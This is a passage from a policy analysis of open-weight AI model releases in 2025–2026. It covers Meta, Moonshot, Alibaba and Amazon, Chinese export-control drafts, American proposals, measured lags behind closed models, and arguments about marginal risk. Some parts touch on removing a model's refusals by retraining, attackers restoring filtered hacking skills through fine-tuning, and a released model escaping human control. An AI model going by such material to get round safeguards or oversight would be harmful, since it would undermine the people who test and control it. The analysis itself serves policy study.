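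The last explanation is that Wang and Zuckerberg were talking about different models, in which case their statements do not strictly contradict each other. Wang was defending the decision on the Muse Spark available that spring, whereas Meta published a later version with additional safety training. But developers usually make later versions more capable, so being newer is no reason to think the published model is less dangerous, unless Meta removed hazardous knowledge or found that the model performed worse on the relevant tasks.

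Commercial timing best explains the sequence of releases, since it accounts for why Meta published the older model and kept the newer one closed. The case that competition led Meta to override a safety judgment is weaker, because Meta already planned to reopen before K3 and added safeguards before publishing. Whether those safeguards were sufficient depends mostly on how Muse Spark Open performs on the April bottleneck tests once it has been retrained to stop refusing requests.

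## Chinese moves toward release controls and American open-model bills, July to December 2026

Zuckerberg partly justified Meta's return to open weights by pointing to DeepSeek and Moonshot. OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with Chinese models when it judged the marginal risk of releasing it. Both arguments depend on Chinese companies continuing to release open weights. In the second half of 2026, the Chinese government considered restricting such releases, and Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship model private.

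If Chinese companies stopped publishing, people would keep the weights they had already downloaded. The baseline for marginal risk would therefore stay fixed while American laboratories kept improving, and the gap between a new American release and anything else available would grow. An American developer that wanted to withhold its weights would also face less pressure on its prices. But a company like Meta, which publishes weights to attract programmers, might gain more from publishing because programmers would have fewer strong open models.

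### The Commerce Ministry's talks with AI companies

Reuters reported on July 7 that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The restrictions could have covered both open-weight and closed models, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). Officials also discussed making it a national-security offence to leak or steal a company's AI technology and restricting funding for AI start-ups.

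Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that officials asked whether to stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced Chinese-designed chips, and considered closer scrutiny of foreign takeovers. These questions suggest that the government wanted to keep valuable technology from foreign competitors as well as prevent misuse.

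Despite the talks, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 nine days after the Reuters report and published its weights on July 27. The government could have prevented the release, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

### Why the Chinese government has favoured open weights

President Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, the day after Moonshot announced K3. He said China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision to keep publishing weights whatever the risk, but Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Xi's next point was about "security and controllability", and the phrase about open source dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. CNAS points out that Xi also used the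 speech to call for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure.

The Chinese government has practical reasons to like open weights. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. A company short of chips struggles to serve customers while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own machines. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to open models. A ministry, bank or army can run an open model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off its access.

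China also has a diplomatic motive for sharing its models. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, through which China offers developing countries access to models. The law professor Zhang Huibin argues that countries using Chinese open models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. The White House made a similar argument for American models in its 2025 Action Plan.

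Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is an unusually clear case of a rival's release changing a developer's policy. Its flagship model was closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said that R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money through its API. He added that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API, so Zhipu had to be open to enter that market. OpenAI never gave such a direct account of why it published gpt-oss. However, Li was explaining a decision to publish more, and he did not say that Zhipu had accepted smaller safety margins to do it.

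### Proposals for a tiered system

Cheung and Wang think the government is moving toward "tiered governance", in which the rules for a release depend on how sensitive the model is. Their main example is a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made in May at a round table held by China's Supreme People's Court. Under the proposal, developers of basic, general-purpose open technology would only have to file information with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would generally not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within strict limits.

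Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the second criterion would cover most strong programming models, because programmers also need to find vulnerabilities to fix their own software.

Chen's tiers depend partly on a technology's strategic importance to China, whereas Özcan and colleagues recommend tiered releases in which a risk assessment and demonstrated safety determine how open a model can be. Under Chen's system, a valuable but fairly harmless model could face tight controls, while a less advanced model that helped people commit crimes might need only a filing.

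None of this was law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August, although a commentary account run by the state broadcaster had begun explaining the idea to the public. Webster doubts that the government fears dissidents using open models, since it already monitors the platforms where they would have to organise. He thinks a serious cyberattack, or proof that a model can help create a new pathogen, is more likely to persuade officials to act.

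Chinese officials may also expect American laboratories to run into new dangers first, since the best Chinese open models are roughly six months behind. That would give officials time to block a Chinese release. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to threaten China with a very large open model, and that the United States, which does, already has better ones. The American lead thus seems to make Chinese developers see their own releases as safer. OpenAI also found it easier to justify gpt-oss because comparable Chinese models were already public.

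### The draft export controls of October 2026

On October 16 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the technical annex. A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three criteria:

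- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the second criterion but probably not the first. Given its number of active parameters, it would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than ten times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The ranking criterion can cover smaller models, but only until newer models push them out of the top ten.

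The Biden administration's short-lived export rule also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it exempted published weights completely, while the Chinese draft exempts only technology that is already public. For other exports, the ministry mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to its answers reported by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 in *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026). The ministry does not count foreign API access as exporting the model, because the customer receives only the model's outputs.

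| How a developer offers a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | No export licence |
| Small version running on a user's device | No export licence |
| Weights that are already public | No export licence |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
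| Other local installation abroad | Licence |

According to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that the simplified procedures would mean approval on filing in most cases. That leaves little room for a safety test. The draft would hardly limit open releases for now, but the ministry would learn of them in advance and have a procedure it could later tighten, for instance by reviewing each application before granting a licence. The draft also slightly favours closed models, since a company that only sells access through an API needs no licence.

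Some parts of the draft are stricter. They would bar companies from exporting models trained on what China calls its "core data", or technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. Companies would also need a licence for AI technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. If officials applied these categories to general-purpose models with strong hacking skills, they could affect open weights much more than the size thresholds would.

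The ministry accepted comments until November 15. Since October 16, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, a requirement that lasts until the final list takes effect. Registration has not stopped releases. On October 23, the Chinese developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered several recent and forthcoming models for open release. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 within days of the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

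Observers differ on how much the draft matters. Chilukuri of CNAS saw a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), emphasised that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could continue expanding abroad while the government gained more oversight. Both can be right, because a licence that is automatic in 2026 might not stay automatic. An American company planning a release for 2027 has some reason to doubt that the best Chinese models will still be open by then, but it can't be sure they will be closed.

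### Alibaba's closed flagships

Chinese companies can also stop publishing weights without a government order. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has alternated between releasing and withholding its strongest models. It published most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max only through an API. In January 2026 Chinese media reported that Alibaba's technical staff wanted to release all the weights, while managers cared more about API revenue. Cheung and Wang write that the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, the cloud division's chief technology officer.

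Alibaba then also kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed. With Qwen 3.8 it again published the weights of its "Max" model, but asked outside companies hosting it for a share of their revenue, as Moonshot had done. In mid-November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and said the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

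The draft export controls are a poor explanation for Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed, even though the model came out a month after them. Alibaba had closed earlier flagships before the draft existed, and the draft would have let it publish Qwen4-Max under an automatic licence. Webster thinks commercial motives best explain the closure of Qwen 3.6. Alibaba is a large cloud provider, so it can serve customers on its own machines and sell them other services. A start-up like Moonshot has far less computing power and depends more on the attention that an open release brings.

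Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed matters for American release decisions, whatever its motive. The model still competes with American models for paying customers, but other companies can't host it cheaply and attackers can't retrain it. An American developer therefore can't cite Qwen4-Max to argue that publishing an equally capable model would add little risk.

### Filtering the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro

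Moonshot tried to reduce the risk from its next model while still releasing the weights. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and a month later K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

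Moonshot showed some restraint by giving up some of the model's ability to make it safer. Filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the hacking test, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose 48 points over the predecessor's, about five sixths of the 57.5-point increase it would have had without filtering.

Filtering training data probably does little to limit a model's hacking ability, because hacking relies on skills that programmers also want, such as reading unfamiliar code, noticing mistakes and trying another approach when one fails. A model can learn these from ordinary software. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that extra training in hacking did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability. Filtering should work better against threats that depend on rare facts or specialised procedures, as some biological weapons do, but the evidence is mixed, since OpenAI's cuts to its biology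 data had no clear effect on gpt-oss.

An attacker with the weights can also try to put back what Moonshot left out. Descriptions of past attacks are easy to find online, though fine-tuning a model this large takes considerable hardware. The 81% is therefore better read as a minimum for what a skilled attacker could get from K3.1 Pro. A more informative test would retrain the published model on cyberattack material and measure how much of the missing ability returns.

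Unlike monitoring, data filtering is compatible with openness. Webster mentions it among the measures that Chinese officials might accept instead of a ban on releases. But a developer can filter the data, find that the model is still dangerous and publish it anyway. Filtering would offer more protection if the developer also committed in advance to withholding the weights of models above a certain level of ability.

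Moonshot's motive for the filtering is unclear. The draft export controls can't have prompted it, because they appeared only a week before the release and a developer has to choose most of its data before training. The ministry's talks with other companies that summer might have influenced Moonshot, and so might the British and American test of K3's hacking skills in July.

K3.1 Pro also raised the baseline for marginal risk, even though Moonshot had tried to limit its abilities. An American open model that scored 75% on the same hacking test would have been a large step beyond the previous Kimi model, but after November it would no longer have stood out.

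### Proposals in Washington

American politicians mostly responded to Chinese open models by trying to increase the supply and use of American ones. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress around the start of September, is meant to promote adoption of American open-source models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Neither aim would require American developers to test models before publishing them.

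On November 20, Republicans Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, urged President Trump to support low-cost American models. Trump had returned hours earlier from meeting Xi in Shenzhen. They warned that China was using AI to make foreign companies dependent on its technology, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. In October, the three most used models on the OpenRouter marketplace were all Chinese.

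Garbarino and Moolenaar wanted the government to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources. They also wanted federal agencies to use those developers' products, which they thought would make private companies more confident in the products. Access to computing would help developers more than most of what the 2025 Action Plan offered, and the ATOM Project had asked for something similar. The reported appeal includes no safety conditions, but the government could easily add some, for example by requiring any laboratory that trains a model on federal machines to let CAISI test the model before publication.

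The leading AI laboratories had asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. On October 23, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer. The paper proposes granting this protection only to laboratories that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

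American laboratories release open weights irregularly, so a company that builds on one model does not know whether a successor will follow. The schedule is meant to remove that uncertainty, which Gupta and his co-authors think is a main reason developers choose Chinese models. They also expect competition among hosts to keep the prices of these models low.

The two halves of the trade conflict somewhat, because the laboratories would get help in preventing rivals from copying their models but would also publish weights that rivals could copy directly. The trade makes more sense for models some way behind the frontier, which have less to protect and are more likely to have substitutes. The proposal asks for "capable" open models and does not ask companies to publish their best ones.

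An independent evaluation would be a stronger check than OpenAI and Meta used for their open releases, where each company decided for itself whether its model was safe enough. It would work only if the evaluators tested what an attacker could do after retraining the model, and if the consequences of failing did not encourage laboratories to game the evaluation. A laboratory that lost its antitrust protection whenever a model failed would have a strong incentive to seek a lenient evaluator. If it always kept the protection, it could avoid publishing anything by submitting models that were bound to fail. A reasonable compromise would let the laboratory keep its protection while it fixed the model or offered a weaker one, so that missing a deadline did not force it to choose between a dangerous release and a legal penalty.

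## How far American developers opened, and how much of it DeepSeek explains

American companies released open weights irregularly, which the Manhattan Institute's proposal was meant to change. The table lists their main releases from January 2025 to early December 2026, excluding smaller versions and models fine-tuned from existing weights. Sizes are in billions of parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, the number of parameters used for each token is in parentheses.

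| Date | Model | Size | Licence | Developer's best closed model that day | Published safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 8, 2025 | Microsoft Phi-4 | 14 | MIT | None of its own | Yes |
| March 12, 2025 | Google Gemma 3 | 27 | Google's own | Gemini 2.0 Pro | Yes |
| April 5, 2025 | Meta Llama 4 Maverick | 400 (17) | Meta's own | None | None under Meta's own framework |
| August 5, 2025 | OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | 117 (5) | Apache 2.0 | o3 | Yes, including retraining |
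| August 23, 2025 | xAI Grok 2.5 | about 270 | xAI's own | Grok 4 | Unclear |
| November 20, 2025 | Ai2 Olmo 3 | 32 | Apache 2.0 | None | Yes |
| January 27, 2026 | Arcee Trinity Large | 400 | Apache 2.0 | None | Unclear |
| By March 2026 | Nvidia Nemotron 3 Super | 120 | Nvidia's own | None | Unclear |
| April 2, 2026 | Google Gemma 4 | 31 | Restricted, according to Epoch AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unclear |
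| July 15, 2026 | Thinking Machines Inkling | 975 (41) | Apache 2.0 | None | Unclear |
| August 10, 2026 | Meta Muse Glimmer | 30 | Apache 2.0 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Unclear |
| October 15, 2026 | Meta Muse Spark Open | 816 (42) | Meta's own | Muse Wonder | Model card, full report promised |
| October 16, 2026 | Reflection AI Beam | about 500 (23) | Unclear | None | Unclear |
| December 1, 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 1,100 (55) | Amazon's own | Unclear | Unclear |

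The last column can't show whether safety margins shrank, because a "yes" may mean a short set of refusal tests or a test as demanding as OpenAI's attempt to build the most dangerous version of its own model. The other columns are better evidence of how often American developers released open weights and how close those models came to the developers' best.

### Did releases become more frequent?

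American developers did not release large open-weight models more often in the year after R1. In 2024 they published at least five models with more than 100 billion parameters: xAI's Grok-1, Databricks' DBRX, Snowflake's Arctic, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1. For 2025 the table lists only three, Llama 4, gpt-oss-120b and Grok 2.5. The number rose to at least seven in 2026, counting Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which the table leaves out. Four of those seven came out on or after July 15.

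R1 could still have had a delayed effect, because a company that decided in early 2025 to build a large open model would have needed a year or more to raise money, buy computing time and train it. Reflection AI fits this timeline. It raised its $2 billion in 2025, unveiled Beam on October 5, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*).

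Much of the increase in 2026 came from companies new to publishing large models. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, debuted with Inkling, which accepts text, images and audio. Ergo was the first open-weight model Amazon had developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Arcee was little known; Raschka (2026) wrote in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that he had not been following it before Trinity Large.

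Google's practice hardly changed. The largest Gemma model had 27 billion parameters in both mid-2024 and March 2025, and 31 billion in April 2026. Google kept Gemma small enough to run on one well-equipped computer. Over the same period, the largest Chinese open models grew to 2.8 trillion parameters.

### Did developers publish models closer to their best?

OpenAI narrowed the gap between its open and closed models once, and then the gap widened. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, against 147.3 for o3 and 150.0 for GPT-5. Its closest match among OpenAI's models was o3-mini, which scores 141.6 and was then six months old. A six-month lag was a major change for OpenAI, which had not released the weights of a large language model since GPT-2. But by April 2026 it was selling GPT-5.5, which scores 158.2,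 and had not released a successor to gpt-oss.

gpt-oss-120b probably didn't beat the best Chinese open models of its time either. Alibaba's Qwen3, released eleven days earlier, scores 145.8. The margin of error is wide, since Epoch AI's range for gpt-oss-120b runs from 135 to 148, but these scores don't suggest that OpenAI was trying to outdo its rivals in what it gave away.

Meta stopped publishing the weights of its best model as soon as it released it. Llama 4, published in April 2025, was the strongest model Meta offered at the time. A year later Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark, which scores 155.1. The best open model Epoch AI lists from that week, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, scores 149.9, so Meta gave up a clear lead among open models. The version of Muse Spark it published in October was no longer its best model. xAI likewise published Grok 2.5 about a year after it first offered Grok 2,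 by which time its best model was Grok 4.

Companies like Ai2, Arcee, Thinking Machines and Reflection published their best models, but they had no stronger closed model to protect. As more such companies enter, the average American developer publishes closer to its own best, even though no established laboratory has changed its behaviour. The evidence for a race in this second sense is therefore weak. The main evidence is OpenAI's decision of August 2025, which the company did not repeat.

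### How far open models trail closed ones

The most recent general estimate, dated December 3, 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It takes each open model's score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the leading American open model, scored 323, which closed models had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

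| Model | Days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By this measure, Chinese developers halved their lag from R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro. But despite the new American releases, the best American open model in December 2026 was further behind than Meta's had been in July 2024, before R1.

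A lag at release is shorter than an average lag, because an open model falls a day further behind every day until a better one replaces it or closed models stop improving. To measure the average, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated every score. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these samples. This generous test gives an average lag of four months. If the open model's best estimate has to exceed the closed model's, the lag is six months. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

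The choice of tests matters at least as much as the statistics. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. It puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models prepare more for public tests. The rankings in Amazon (2026) also depended on the test. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 77.9, both ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On a set of very long tasks that Amazon had kept private, Opus 5.5 scored 60.1, Ergo 20.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 13.1.

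In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months at cyberattacks, based on two kinds of test. In the first, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the second, each model made ten attempts at simulated attacks on whole networks, and GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI put less weight on the second result because it had far fewer networks than short tasks. It also said it had not tried hard to bring out the open models' full abilities, so their real lag may be slightly shorter.

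AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Dangerous abilities are publicly available despite that lag. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

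All these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models that they have not released, so open models are further behind the most capable models than these estimates indicate.

### What investors expected from open releases

If open releases threaten closed developers, investors might react differently to open and closed models. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, the economist Björkegren (2026) compared 23 open and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to August 2025, mainly using interest rates on US government bonds. Investors' expectations about growth, inflation and borrowing affect these rates.

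The study covers the 15 trading days before and after each release, because news often leaks early and investors take time to work out what a model can do. These periods often overlap. gpt-oss and GPT-5, for example, came out two days apart. Björkegren therefore estimated the effects of all the releases together:

change in the rate on day t = usual daily change + Σ α(s) + Σ β(s) + random noise

Here α(s) is the effect of an open release s days away from day t, β(s) is the same for a closed release, and the sums run over all releases close enough to matter. Adding up α(s) over the whole period gives the total effect of a typical open release. The method assumes that the effects of overlapping releases add together.

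Rates on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The difference held in most checks, including comparisons with randomly chosen dates, but the rise around open releases was less certain. How good the models were, how far they trailed the frontier and whether the open ones were Chinese did not explain the pattern.

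Björkegren suggests that open models may let many more companies invest in AI, which would increase borrowing and raise interest rates. Other explanations are possible, including that investors expected open models to bring faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe. None of these explanations would mean that closed developers lose money, so the bond results provide little evidence about the threat to them.

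Share prices are more direct evidence of that threat, but the results are too noisy to be conclusive. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Adding the releases of 2025 made the difference slightly positive for Google and Amazon. Many of these differences were not statistically significant. The companies are also poor stand-ins for closed developers, since Meta published open models itself and Nvidia sells chips to both open and closed developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had the most to lose, but their shares were not listed. The study also leaves out Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models put the most pressure on American developers in 2026.

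### What R1 explains

R1 probably had its clearest effect on OpenAI, since no other single event explains the timing of the company's March 2025 promise as well. R1 also gave later projects an example to imitate. Huxiu's *Reflection AI发布开放权重模型Beam，主攻编程与推理任务* (2026) describes Reflection as a company that set out to be the "American DeepSeek".

R1 can't explain releases that were already planned when it appeared. Microsoft published Phi-4's weights twelve days before R1 came out. Google had been releasing Gemma models since early 2024, and Meta had already promised to keep improving Llama. R1 also doesn't explain why Meta kept its best model closed in 2026.

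American developers would probably have acted in much the same way without R1. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined four benchmarks on which DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. Qwen was already popular, and Kimi K2 arrived in July 2025. Pressure from Chinese open models would probably have built within the year anyway, though OpenAI might have reacted later.

### The wider run of Chinese releases

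The Chinese models that followed R1 better explain the timing of the American releases in 2026, and American developers measured themselves against those models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* that Reflection meant Beam to compete with GLM-5.2. Zuckerberg named DeepSeek and Moonshot when he announced Meta's return to open weights. Chinese releases also created a market for American open-weight models. According to Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, Beam could serve Western companies and governments that don't want to use Chinese models or aren't allowed to.

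Kimi K3 may have affected when Thinking Machines and Reflection published their models and how they advertised them, but it can't have caused them to start building the models. Thinking Machines published Inkling the day before Moonshot announced K3. Reflection released Beam less than three months after K3, but according to Huxiu, it had trained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens and then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with 10,500 Nvidia chips. Reflection must have planned most of that work before July.

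Chinese competition also doesn't explain why American companies responded so differently to it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all faced the same Chinese models, but in 2026 Anthropic published no weights, OpenAI released no successor to gpt-oss, Google offered a small open-weight model and Meta released a large one.

### Customers who want cheap models they control

Amazon said it opened Ergo because of demand from customers, who had told it that open weights put them "in control of their AI", whether they wanted to run a model on their own hardware or train it on their own data. Cost matters too. Björkegren cites two studies that found open models 70 to 90% cheaper than closed ones of equal ability. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, complained that closed frontier tools were too expensive and left customers unsure about their intellectual property, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's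 Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

This demand explains what kinds of models companies published. Ergo and Beam are built for programming and for agents that do office work, where a customer may run the same task thousands of times and a small saving per task adds up. Lambert expected open models to gain most in this sort of repetitive work (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026). Thinking Machines admitted that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Willison describes it as a base for customers to adapt with Tinker, the company's paid training service, so the free weights help to sell that service.

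Demand is less useful for explaining when developers opened their models. Hospitals and banks wanted to keep their data on their own machines long before 2025, and Llama already served them. Then Chinese models became good enough to meet the same demand, so an American company that released no open weights was now losing those users to competitors. Companies also like to say they are doing what customers asked for, so Amazon's statement can't show how much demand mattered compared with its other interests.

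### Chip and cloud companies

Amazon has other interests in Ergo, because it designs and rents out its own AI chips and has optimised the model to run on them. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a fast version on Amazon's newest chip produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with more than 400 for the standard version. Anyone may download the weights, but customers who want that speed have to rent Amazon's machines.

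Nvidia helped fund even more of the releases in the table. It made Nemotron, contributed half of Ai2's large grant and invested about $800 million in Reflection, which had raised more than $4 billion, according to Huxiu. Nvidia and other investors thus paid for a Reflection cluster about the size that Lambert had asked for in 2025, which the Action Plan had not funded.

These interests explain who could afford to publish large models without earning much from them. They don't explain the change after 2024 very well, because Nvidia already had the same reason to support open models when it released Nemotron-4 that year. They can also discourage a company from publishing open models. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, which may be why it took until December 2026 to publish a model of this size. These interests also explain little about OpenAI's release of gpt-oss,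 since OpenAI was not selling chips or renting out computers at the time.

### Views held before 2025

Long-held views explain why developers like Ai2 kept publishing whether or not Chinese developers did, but they don't reliably predict what a company will do when its circumstances change. Zuckerberg believed in open source throughout, but Meta still withheld Muse Spark's weights. Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history, and OpenAI then published one generation of open models.

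Murati's case is similar. She was at OpenAI in 2019 when it held back GPT-2, and seven years later her own company, Thinking Machines, released the weights of Inkling, a model more than 600 times as large. Axios noted that this doesn't mean the company will open its later models, and that Murati may decide case by case, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

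## What models of release decisions say about holding back when rivals release

A company that decides release by release has to judge what withholding a model would still achieve once a rival has published a similar one. In 2026 several researchers built formal models of such decisions. The researchers mostly had to assume their inputs, so their results can't settle whether a particular company should publish, but they show which facts the answer depends on.

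### The substitution argument

The usual case against restraint goes like this:

1. A rival has published a comparable model.
2. People who want to cause harm can use the rival's model.
3. Withholding another one therefore prevents little harm.
4. Withholding also has a cost, because programmers build on the rival's model and the developer loses influence over them.
5. The developer should publish.

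Several companies have put versions of this reasoning into their safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. One example was OpenAI's clause on rivals with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk "would be small".

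The first premise fails if the rival's model is comparable overall but not in the capability that makes a model dangerous. Kimi K3, for example, came close to the best closed models on general tests but was well behind them in the joint British and American test of hacking skills. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Opus 4, which the company flagged as a possible weapons risk, with DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks and was free to download. They concede that those benchmarks do not match the tests behind Anthropic's warning, so R1 may not have been a substitute for Opus 4 in the capability that prompted the warning.

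The second premise depends on who can use the rival's model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running K3, which a government laboratory can afford but a lone criminal usually can't. Williams and colleagues add that the premise also requires would-be attackers to know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths.

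If a rival will release a substitute in six months, withholding a model works for six months, and how much that helps depends on whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

Some critics reject the argument on moral grounds. The online post *marginal risk is bs* describes a biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the existence of another equally careless laboratory would not make this acceptable. But the two laboratories' risks add up to almost 2% a month, whereas the substitution argument assumes that the same attacker would have used the other model. The analogy therefore fits accidents and loss of control better than deliberate misuse. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second one could double the risk.

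They also give an example in which no single company changes the outcome. A worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. So a developer may share responsibility for the harm even if withholding its model would have changed nothing.

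### Commey's model of who gains from a release

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defence. It can choose among four policies:

- **Controlled access:** people use the model through a hosted service or with the laboratory's approval.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model before the public does.
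- **Safeguarded open weights:** the laboratory publishes the weights with default protections.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** it publishes them with few or no protections.

Three groups respond to this choice. If the laboratory restricts its model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, might steal the weights, distil the hosted version or use a foreign release to get the capability. Opportunistic adversaries misuse a model mainly when it is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

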